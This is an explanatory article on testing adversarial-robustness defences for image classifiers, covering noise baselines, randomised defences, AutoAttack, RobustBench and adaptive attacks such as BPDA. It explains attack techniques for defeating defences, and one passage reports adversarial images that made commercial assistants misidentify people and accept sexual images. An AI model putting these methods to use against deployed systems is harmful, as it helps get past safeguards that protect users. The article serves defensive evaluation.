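Take an image x₀ that a linear classifier gets right, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary between the two labels is flat and lies at some distance d from x₀, so only movement straight towards the boundary matters. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. Its component towards the boundary is therefore normally distributed with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The classifier makes an error when this component is larger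 than d:

μ = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ)

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and Φ(t) is the probability that Z is less than t. Solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is at distance 0.23. The length of the noise is about σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A model that is right on 99% of random changes of length 5.54 thus has an error more than 20 times closer. This is possible because the noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, while an attacker can put the whole change in the direction of the nearest error. In three dimensions, the typical noise would have length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

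The formula also suggests a test for defences. If a defence doubled the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.47, the error rate at σ = 0.1 would fall from 1% to about 1 in 600,000, and the model could withstand twice as much noise before its error rate reached 1%. A defence that moves errors away from the image should greatly improve accuracy under noise. If accuracy doesn't improve, the errors have probably stayed where they were and the attack is failing to find them.

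Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they compared the σ that gave a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images were close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of copies with added noise (σ = 0.08) "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula estimates that the nearest image with this wrong label is at distance 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so the formula's distance doesn't guarantee that the network classifies closer images correctly.

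A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the model. Whatever the shape of the error region, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The bound applies to distances from the noisy images, not from the clean one.

Ford and colleagues then tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already shown to rely on vanishing gradients, a form of gradient masking. These included JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, and random resizing and padding. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. The developers could have discovered this without designing an attack, since the test only requires averaging accuracy over noisy images.

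Saving noisy images as JPEGs can distort the results of this test. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of images correctly when the testers added strong noise in memory, but only 10% when they used published files with the same kind of noise, because JPEG compression had left small artefacts.

A defence can pass the noise test without being robust, most easily by training on noisy images, so Carlini and colleagues warn developers not to train on the noise they plan to use as a test. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a network trained on noisy images against Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores. The attack succeeded on every ImageNet image it tried, as it did against the ordinary network, but failed on 15.9% of images against an adversarially trained network.

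Errors can also be too rare for sampling to detect. If 10,000 noisy copies produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. In a linear model, that rate would put the nearest error 3.4σ from the input, or 0.34 when σ is 0.1. In a network with a curved boundary, a thin region of errors could lie much closer and still contain almost none of the noisy copies.

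Failing the test isn't conclusive either. Adversarial training on MNIST handwritten digits made a network more robust to small adversarial perturbations but no more robust to noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network's decision boundary, which is far from linear. A failure is still a good reason to suspect gradient masking and to try stronger attacks.

### Noise as a rival defence

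Many defences work by disturbing something, such as the image, the training process or the scores that the model returns. Almost any disturbance can hinder an attack, so a comparison with the undefended model may show a gain unrelated to the defence's particular design. To check for this, testers can replace the proposed mechanism with plain random noise. If the noise does equally well, the gain can't be attributed to the design.

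The noise has to be comparable to the defence. Testers can match its size, so that it changes the pixels or the scores by the same average amount as the defence. This isolates the mechanism, because only the pattern of the changes differs. They can instead increase the noise until it lowers clean accuracy as much as the defence does. This is closer to the choice a user faces, since the defence lowers the accuracy the user gets. In both cases, testers need to attack the noise with a method designed for noise.

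The clearest example of matching a baseline to a defence by lost accuracy comes from privacy. A membership inference attack uses a trained model to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in its training data. One protection is DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise at every step. With enough noise, it gives a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but the noise lowers accuracy. Empirical defences give no guarantee but are supposed to resist realistic attacks while keeping accuracy higher.

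*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five empirical defences. All five reached at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but none of their original evaluations included a DP-SGD baseline with more than 80%. The defences' developers had mostly used the original DP-SGD without later improvements. They had also kept enough noise for a moderate privacy guarantee, which no current technique can combine with high accuracy on this dataset.

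Aerni and colleagues reduced the noise in DP-SGD until it was about as accurate as the empirical defences. Its guarantee then meant nothing in practice, but the empirical defences have no guarantee, so the baseline doesn't need one. The researchers also used later improvements to DP-SGD and tuned its settings for both accuracy and resistance to attack.

Aerni and colleagues also strengthened the attack. The attack trains many copies of a model, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles more on that record. They adapted it to each defence and measured its success on the most vulnerable records, because averages over a whole dataset can hide a complete failure. Their extreme example is a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data and nothing else. In a dataset of 50,000 records, the attack's average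 detection rate would exceed its false alarm rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, even though that person has no privacy.

The study measured the worst case efficiently by planting artificial records that imitate the most vulnerable ones. The five defences leaked about ten times as much as the standard evaluation had measured, and their ranking changed completely. The DP-SGD baseline protected privacy better than all five at similar accuracy. It also uses modern training techniques, so the result doesn't show that noise alone would beat the defences. But those techniques were available to everyone, and a new defence should have to beat the best version of the old method.

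### Why randomised defences often fail

Some defences randomly rotate, resize or add noise to each image before classification, so the attacker cannot know exactly what the classifier will receive. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most published defences of this kind can be broken without this averaging.

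They began with a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they gave each attack 50 gradient calculations. Ordinary PGD took 50 steps, and the averaging version took 10 steps with five random rotations each. Both succeeded every time. They then turned off the averaging in earlier attacks on five published defences and adjusted the step size and the number of steps. Success rates were between 96.1% and 100%. Against one defence, 200 gradient calculations were enough, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. Each PGD step uses a new random draw, so many small steps average over the randomness anyway.

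Stronger randomness hinders attacks but also causes the classifier to make mistakes. Developers usually respond by training the classifier on randomly altered images until it can tolerate them. Gao and colleagues show with a very simple classifier that this training removes the protection.

Each input is a single number x, and there are two equally common classes, labelled −1 and +1. Within each class, x is normally distributed around the label with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may shift x by up to ε. Gao and colleagues follow the classifier through four stages:

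1. Without a defence, the best classifier answers +1 if x is above zero and −1 if it is below. It is right with probability Φ(1), and it stays right under attack with probability Φ(1 − ε).
2. The defence adds a random number θ to x, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The classifier still uses zero as its boundary. Inputs from class +1 now centre on 2, farther from the boundary, but those from class −1 centre on zero, so the classifier gets half of them wrong.
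3. The developers train the classifier on the noisy inputs, and its boundary moves to 1. This corrects for the shift, but the extra spread from the noise remains.
4. To make the answers stable, the system classifies x many times with fresh noise and takes a majority vote. As the number of votes grows, the noise cancels out and the answer becomes the same as the undefended classifier's.

The table applies their formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

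| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise added, no training | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Trained on noisy inputs | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Trained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correct answers that survive the attack. Adding noise first raises this share from 82.2% to 85.7%. Training the classifier to ignore the noise then removes about half of the gain, and the vote removes the rest. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting the protection always shrinks as the classifier learns to ignore the noise.

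When every input is counted, as in the last column, noise lowers robust accuracy from 69.1% to 60.9%, because it causes more errors than it prevents. The defended classifier does not beat the undefended one at any stage. A harmful defence can therefore look useful if testers report the attack success rate only on correctly classified inputs and leave out clean accuracy.

Larger systems showed the same trade-off between protection and tolerance. BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations to each image, was so complex that it took three years to break. Gao and colleagues tested a version with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but attacks then succeeded nearly 100% of the time. They found a similar but weaker effect with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies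 many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Randomised smoothing can still be used to prove that an answer will not change under perturbations within a certain budget, which most other randomised defences cannot do.

### Repeated tries and fixed noise

Randomness also gives an attacker an advantage, because an input that fails once may succeed on the next try. If a randomised model labels an input correctly with probability p, and each try uses fresh noise, the probability that it is right N times in a row is pᴺ. With p = 0.95, this is 36% after 20 tries and less than 1% after 100. Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor". The attacker needs no gradients or scores and can resubmit the same input.

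A model that uses the same noise every time gives the same answer each time it sees the same input. It may be wrong on some inputs, but repeated tries don't lower its accuracy. To compare fixed noise with fresh noise, Lucas and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results into majority votes. Under repeated tries, randomised smoothing was less accurate than its fixed-noise version, even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original defence. The difference matters only when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker, and an attacker who gets one attempt gains nothing from it.

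They also tested whether the randomness contributed to robustness in the first place. For three defences, they replaced the random draws with fixed ones and attacked both versions with PGD:

- **Randomised smoothing:** the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies.
- **An energy-based defence**, which adds noise to an image and then nudges it towards more typical images: the two versions were almost identical.
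- **DiffPure**, which adds noise and then removes it with an image-generating model: robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and with three the gap disappeared.

So most of the measured robustness came from the voting or the clean-up step. DiffPure is a partial exception, since using three patterns instead of one added 21 points. It isn't clear whether the extra patterns made the defence stronger or just made PGD less effective. If PGD is too weak against both versions, their scores can be similar and still far too high. Gao and colleagues point out that DiffPure is complicated and takes a lot of computation to test, so the 88% may well fall under a better attack.

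A fixed-noise version of a defence is useful to testers even if nobody deploys it. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random draw whenever developers credit randomness for a defence's success. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, testers can bring the randomness back gradually and check that the attack's success rate falls. However, the proof behind randomised smoothing assumes random noise, so it does not apply when the noise is fixed.

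### Defences against query attacks

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues say in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, a blog post about their work, that randomised defences make black-box attacks harder. They found no evidence that defences that randomly transform the input work against white-box attackers.

In a score-based query attack, the attacker makes small changes to an image and uses the model's scores to find which directions lower the score of the correct label. Qin and colleagues studied a defence that adds fresh Gaussian noise to every query, so the scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the attacker's change. In their analysis, the defence's effect depends on the ratio ν/μ, where ν is the size of the defender's noise and μ is the size of the attacker's test change. If ν is much smaller than μ, the attacker can still see the effect of the change. On CIFAR-10,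 the NES attack almost always succeeded when ν and μ were both 0.01.

The attacker can respond by making larger test changes, but these estimate the right direction less precisely. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%. The attacker can also send each query several times and average the answers. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image and ν = 0.02, averaging over ten repeats cut the failure rate of Square Attack from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.3% to 17.1% on ImageNet. NES did slightly worse with averaging on ImageNet because the repeats used up queries it needed for more steps.

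Training on noisy images also has a different effect against attackers with limited queries. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network to tolerate more noise, then raised ν from 0.02 to 0.05. The failure rate of Square Attack rose from 11.6% to 37.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.6% to 92.4%. The apparent conflict with the result from Gao and colleagues arises because the two groups considered different attackers. An attacker who sees the model can calculate the gradient through the noise, but one with limited queries has to estimate it from noisy scores. More noise makes that estimate worse even if the classifier can ignore it. The protection depends on the query limit, and adversarial training alone did better against this attack, with a failure rate of 49.9%.

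Noise is thus a strong baseline for any new defence against query attacks. The evaluations of two defences from 2026 include it, but neither matches the noise to the defence.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose changing the model's scores to point the attacker in a wrong direction without changing the predicted label. They compare this with adding preset levels of noise to the input or the output. The table shows the average total change in the output probabilities on ImageNet and the success rate of Bandit Attack against a ResNet-50 under the ℓ∞ budget.

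| Defence | Average change in output | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.1% |
| Input noise | 0.11 | 45.6% |
| Output noise | 0.26 | 76.0% |
| Gradient confusion | 0.58 | 35.7% |

Gradient confusion changed the scores about five times as much as input noise did and lowered the attack success rate by a further 10 points. Output noise changed the scores more than input noise but protected less, so the size of the change isn't all that matters. Still, these results can't separate the effect of misleading the attacker from the effect of a larger disturbance. A matched control would add noise to the scores until the average change equalled gradient confusion's 0.58, while keeping the original label's score the highest.

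Javeri and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on a different network, a vision transformer. The better of two tactics succeeded 30.1% of the time against gradient confusion, and 36.2% and 40.5% against two other defences. They left the noise baselines out of this test. Input noise had been nearly as effective as gradient confusion against the ordinary Bandit Attack on the same network, which succeeded 25.1% of the time against noise and 21.9% against gradient confusion. Gradient confusion gives the same answer to repeated queries, so averaging should not weaken it as it weakens noise, but without the noise baselines the adaptive test doesn't show how large this advantage is.

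In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) compare random input noise with a defence that alters the reported gap between the model's top two scores. The reported gap jumps between an upper and a lower line as the true gap changes, so an attacker can't easily tell whether a new image is closer to fooling the model. They test both against four versions of Square Attack. On a WideResNet, the lowest accuracy under any version was 60.9% with the new defence, 46.4% with noise at ν = 0.01, and 53.1% with noise at ν = 0.02. The larger noise also caused errors on 4.2% of the clean images, while the new defence caused none.

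The noise levels were not matched in size or cost, and accuracy was still rising as the noise increased, so more noise might have narrowed the gap under attack. However, none of the four versions averages over repeated queries. Averaging roughly halved Square Attack's failure rate on ImageNet in tests by Qin and colleagues, so the noise baseline may look stronger here than it is.

Fu and colleagues ran one comparison that is close to a matched control. In a second version of their defence, a coin flip replaces the fixed pattern in choosing between the upper and lower lines. Its lowest accuracy was 61.3%, almost the same as with the fixed pattern, so under these attacks the pattern itself added essentially nothing compared with random choice. But both versions use the same two lines, which plain noise would not, and the coin-flip version is the one that averaging would probably weaken. A full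 control would replace both lines with noise of the same average size, leave the label unchanged, and let the attacker average over the noise.

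## Comparison with established defences

RobustBench lists an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. A defence that raised robust accuracy to 15% would have a real effect, but nobody would have much reason to use it, because networks that score over 70% are free to download. Developers therefore need to compare a new defence with the best existing ones as well as with an undefended network.

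k-WTA, the defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, shows the difference. In late 2020, the RobustBench leaderboard gave it a robust accuracy of 18.50%, which is far better than nothing. The network that Mądry and colleagues had defended with adversarial training in 2017 scored 44.04%.

A new defence doesn't need the highest robust accuracy if it has another advantage. Croce and colleagues include networks designed to be small or to need little compute to train. A fair comparison for such a network is an established defence of similar size or training compute.

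### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual reference for defences that come without proofs. It aims to minimise the loss on the worst image within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the mean over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, f_θ is the network, and δ is the change to training image x. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is training on the images that the attack produces. In practice the two alternate:

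1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with several steps of PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and run the attack again, since the new weights have different weak points.

With ten PGD steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. A one-step attack is cheaper but risks gradient masking.

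The result also depends on network size and training length. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Training for too long also makes the network less robust. locuslab's *Robust overfitting* (2020), the code release for a study of this problem, reports that the error rate under attack on test images starts to rise after the first cut in the learning rate, well before training has converged. Developers can therefore weaken an adversarial-training baseline by stopping too early or too late.

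Adversarial training is still the leading defence in 2026, with larger networks and more training images, many of them synthetic. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 44.04% for the original network to 65.87% in October 2020 and 73.71% in 2024. In May 2026, the RobustBench project's model list had no entry newer than 2024. It isn't clear whether progress has stalled or developers have stopped submitting models.

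### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a natural reference for defences that claim provable robustness. It classifies copies of an image with Gaussian noise added and takes a majority vote. Its proof guarantees that the winning label stays the same if an attacker changes the image by less than a certain ℓ2 distance.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If the attacker shifts the image by δ, all the noisy copies shift with it, and some leave the region where the classifier gives that label. The label loses most votes when the region has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, its share of the votes is still

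Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. The label keeps its majority while this share is above one half, which is true whenever

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p)

This is the formula for the distance to the nearest error in a linear classifier, with p in place of 1 − μ. The distance is exact for a linear classifier, and for any other network it is the minimum distance at which the majority vote could change.

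If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58. Testers have to estimate p by sampling, which limits the distance they can prove. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, testers can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, at 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 0.95. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it also causes more errors, which lowers p.

The certificate guarantees a stable label, which may still be wrong. It also limits changes by their ℓ2 distance, so it covers only small ℓ∞ changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, three times the 0.58 guaranteed in the example. That guarantee covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.7/255.

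RobustBench leaves randomised models out of its rankings. Croce and colleagues are generally suspicious of randomised defences, but in May 2026 they made an exception for randomised smoothing because it offers provable guarantees. Smoothing's certified accuracy isn't directly comparable with another defence's accuracy under attack. If a new defence has 60% accuracy under attack and smoothing has 45% certified accuracy, the new defence may still be less robust, because 60% is an upper bound on its robust accuracy and 45% is a lower bound on smoothing's.

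### Weak reference defences

Comparison with an established defence is useful only if that defence works. In late 2020, RobustBench listed one defence from ICCV 2019 at 0.28% robust accuracy and one from ICLR 2020 at 0.26%. A new defence could beat both by 20 points, but that would show little more than beating an undefended model.

A broken defence can also make a sound one look bad if testers copy the broken defence's published robust accuracy instead of measuring it again. For example, the published figure for k-WTA is 52.4%, which is higher than the adversarially trained network's 44.04%.

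A sound reference defence can still be out of date or trained with fewer resources. With the same architecture, one adversarial training method from October 2020 reached 65.87% robust accuracy with extra training images and 57.14% without them. A 2023 method reached 70.69% on a large network and 67.31% on a smaller one. Developers who train a large network on extra data and compare it with the 2017 result could report a gain of 20 points without any new idea. The comparison of privacy defences with DP-SGD showed that developers also need to tune the reference as carefully as their own method.

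### The DEEPSEC benchmark

At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a software platform in which they had reimplemented many published attacks and defences to compare them systematically. They concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. They also found that a basic form of adversarial training protected better than the PGD version, and that a basic method called NAT had the best average score on CIFAR-10.

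*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) argued that DEEPSEC's results were fundamentally flawed. In earlier attacks on the same defences, NAT had been less robust than PGD adversarial training under every measure of change to the input, and most of the defences in the DEEPSEC study had 0% robust accuracy against the best known attacks.

One cause was DEEPSEC's poor implementation of PGD adversarial training. Ling and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, compared with 83 for the original handwritten-digit model, and used a much smaller network than the method calls for. They also included unaltered images in the loss, although the original method trains only on altered ones.

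Ling and colleagues also generated the adversarial examples on the undefended model and then tested each defended model on them. In a 2019 GitHub thread, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner*, Carlini compared this to testing existing malware on a computer that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. The malware would fail, but only because its writers had assumed the usual order.

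The replay also distorted the ranking of attacks, making LLC look more effective against PGD adversarial training than its stronger, iterative version. LLC's 39% success rate was measured only on the 134 images, out of 1,000, that had fooled the undefended model, while the iterative version's 16.3% was measured on all 1,000. LLC had therefore fooled about 52 images and the iterative version 163.

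DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average score across attacks, not by robust accuracy, so a defence that always stopped nine of ten attacks but never stopped the tenth would have scored 90%. The averages also mixed threat models, including some the defences' developers had never claimed to cover.

Several attacks in DEEPSEC were weaker than they should have been. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 30.4% of the time on handwritten digits, but 66% of the time on the same model when Carlini rewrote the attack. PGD succeeded 82.4% of the time, compared with 100% in earlier work. Some perturbation budgets were so large that an attacker could turn any image solid grey. In one case a larger budget lowered the attack's success rate, which should be impossible because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

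Ling and colleagues gave no error bars. Carlini ran their fast gradient sign attack 16 times and found a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With that much variation, two single runs would have to differ by about 19 points for the gap to reach two standard errors.

The DEEPSEC team replied to two of these criticisms on GitHub. In the thread *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), they admitted that they had carelessly mixed unaltered images into the training and promised a fix, but said this should not weaken the defence. Aleksander Mądry, who had helped to develop PGD adversarial training, answered that mixing in unaltered images does make models less robust. The team said the 20 epochs and the smaller network were fair because every defence had the same settings. Mądry agreed that comparing defences with a fixed architecture and training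 length can be valid, but only if the other settings are carefully tuned. He added that such a comparison does not support broad conclusions if the set-up could severely weaken one of the defences.

Testing every defence with identical settings prevents one from looking better just because it uses a larger network, but it favours the methods that happen to suit those settings. Developers can avoid this by reporting two comparisons, one on a shared architecture with each method tuned for it, and one with each method in its best configuration.

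On the replayed attacks, the team pointed out that their paper specified an attacker who knew the model but not the defence. They added that adaptive attacks depend on the attacker's skill and that nobody can prove a given one is the best. That is true, but running ordinary PGD directly on each defended model takes little extra skill, and the team said their software could do this for most of the defences. Carlini replied that the paper should state its limits wherever it drew general conclusions. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attackers.

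### AutoAttack

A standard test avoids some of these problems by subjecting every defence to the same strong attacks. AutoAttack has no settings for testers to adjust, so they cannot weaken it with a badly chosen step size. It runs four attacks:

- **PGD with cross-entropy loss**, the usual training loss. The attack adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- **PGD with a loss based on score differences.** Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes no labels, but it can make the cross-entropy gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. This loss divides one gap between scores by another, so the multiplication cancels out.
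- **FAB**, which looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label.
- **Square Attack**, the score-based attack from the tests of noise defences, which makes random changes to square patches.

In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues with 50 CIFAR-10 images, an adversarially trained network classified 46 correctly before any attack and 29 (58%) under an ordinary PGD attack. The first attack in AutoAttack left 27 correct, and the second, run only on those 27, succeeded on one more, which lowered robust accuracy to 52%. Larger tests show similar gaps. For one adversarially trained network, the developers reported 58% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack gave 53.42% on the full test set.

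Testers can still misuse AutoAttack. The developers of SODEF, which adds a layer that solves a differential equation, ran AutoAttack on the underlying network and then tested SODEF on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example or when the network is already wrong, so most of these images were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured 60.9% robust accuracy with this method, but 52.2% when they used images from an attack that altered every image.

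### RobustBench

The organisers of RobustBench run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. They also ask outside researchers to try adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. They generally exclude three kinds of defence:

- **Models whose gradients are mostly zero**, for instance because they round the input. Attackers then need gradient-free methods, which are weaker, or a substitute gradient designed for that model.
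- **Models with random steps.** Their answers can change from one run to the next, and the noise makes ordinary attacks much less effective.
- **Models that run an optimisation loop on each input.** Calculating gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds often make attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard test is reliable for them. They acknowledge that their rules may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence could violate the rules.

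AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness within these limits. On k-WTA, it lowered the reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had found many errors that the gradient attacks missed. An attacker with less information should not do better, so this was a sign of gradient masking. When the organisers restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

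The table shows the leading results in the project's model list as of May 2026.

| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Date | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | December 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

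### What a leaderboard entry establishes

A leaderboard entry shows that a network withstood a strong standard test on a particular dataset and perturbation budget. Its score is still an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and small differences in rank mean little. The leading ImageNet network is 0.12 percentage points ahead of the next one, a difference of six images out of 5,000, while the standard error of each score is about 0.7 points.

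A high leaderboard rank doesn't show which part of a method is responsible for the result, because entries differ in architecture, training data and training time. Developers who want to credit a new training method should compare their model with entries that match it in all three.

Robustness to small pixel changes may not carry over to other kinds of change. In a test by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an undefended network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training helps on average across the full set of corruptions, which includes blur and noise. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

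The leaderboard covers image classifiers, but many people now use models that answer questions about images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on publicly available image models and sent the altered images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six systems misidentify people or accept sexual images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. The attacks did not require knowledge of the systems' weights or architecture, and the researchers regard the robustness of such systems as largely unsolved.

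## Attacks designed for the defence under test

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so it can miss errors that a particular defence hides from all four. Testers design an adaptive attack for a specific defence. Athalye and colleagues define it as one that testers construct only after the developers have fully specified the defence. If the developers then change the defence, perhaps to block that attack, the testers have to design a new one.

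### How testers build an adaptive attack

The work usually goes through five steps:

1. **Find what stops the ordinary attack.** Testers look for steps without a useful gradient, random steps, long chains of computation, or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs.
2. **Replace the obstructing part during the search.** A smooth or simpler substitute lets the attack find a direction to move in.
3. **Change the objective if necessary.** The objective is the number that the search tries to raise, such as the loss. It has to measure progress towards fooling the whole system.
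4. **Tune the search.** Testers try more steps, other step sizes and new starting points, or switch to an attack that needs no gradients.
5. **Score the results on the intact defence.** An input counts only if it fools the complete, unmodified system within the perturbation budget.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences in roughly this way in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They describe how they arrived at each attack, because earlier papers had mostly shown only the final, successful one. Their main advice is to keep the attack simple. They begin with gradient descent on a suitable objective and add complications only when that fails, since it is easier to see why a simple attack failed. A complicated defence often depends on one or two components, so the attack can concentrate on those.

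### Replacing a step that has no gradient

Suppose that a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification, with halves rounding up. Take an image with only three pixel values, 0.27, 0.64 and 0.52, and a linear classifier that computes

score = 2·g(x₁) − g(x₂) + g(x₃)

where g is the rounding step. The label is correct as long as the score is above 0.25. The attacker may change each value by up to 0.03, which is close to the usual budget of 8/255.

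The rounded image is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, so the score is 0.5. As with any rounding defence, the gradient is zero, so PGD stays at its starting point. A random start helps only if the first two values both cross into the next tenth, which happens about one time in 18. In a real image, far more values would have to cross in the right direction at once.

Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A network computes its scores in a forward pass, from image to output, and its gradient in a backward pass, from output to image. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass but swaps it for a smooth function in the backward pass. Rounding returns nearly the value that it receives, so the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The attacker then uses

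∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

In the example, this gradient is (2, −1, 1), so at each step the attacker lowers the first and third values by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01.

| Step | Image | Image after rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27, 0.64, 0.52 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.26, 0.65, 0.51 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.66, 0.50 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.49 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.2 |

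Step 2 does not change the score, but the substitute gradient still gives a direction, and step 3 changes the label. Without the rounding, the same altered image would not fool the classifier, because its score would fall from 0.42 to 0.30, still above 0.25. Rounding cancelled the change to the third value but enlarged the changes to the other two from 0.03 to 0.1. The defence would help on an image whose values lie far from the rounding boundaries.

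BPDA uses the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. Even when the substitute is limited to the backward pass, each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

One of their targets was thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the encoding alone, and BPDA lowered this to 0%. With adversarial training added, they reported 80%, which BPDA lowered to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. The developers had trained the network against their own attack, which was too weak to teach it to resist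 a stronger one.

BPDA also works when a gradient exists but is unstable or takes too much computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical images before classification. Its developers had ruled out an attack on the whole system, partly because the chain of computation was so long. BPDA skips that chain in the backward pass, and it reduced accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

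### Averaging over random steps

Averaging the gradient over many random draws, the usual response to randomised defences, is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker wants an image that fools the classifier on average over the random transformations t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

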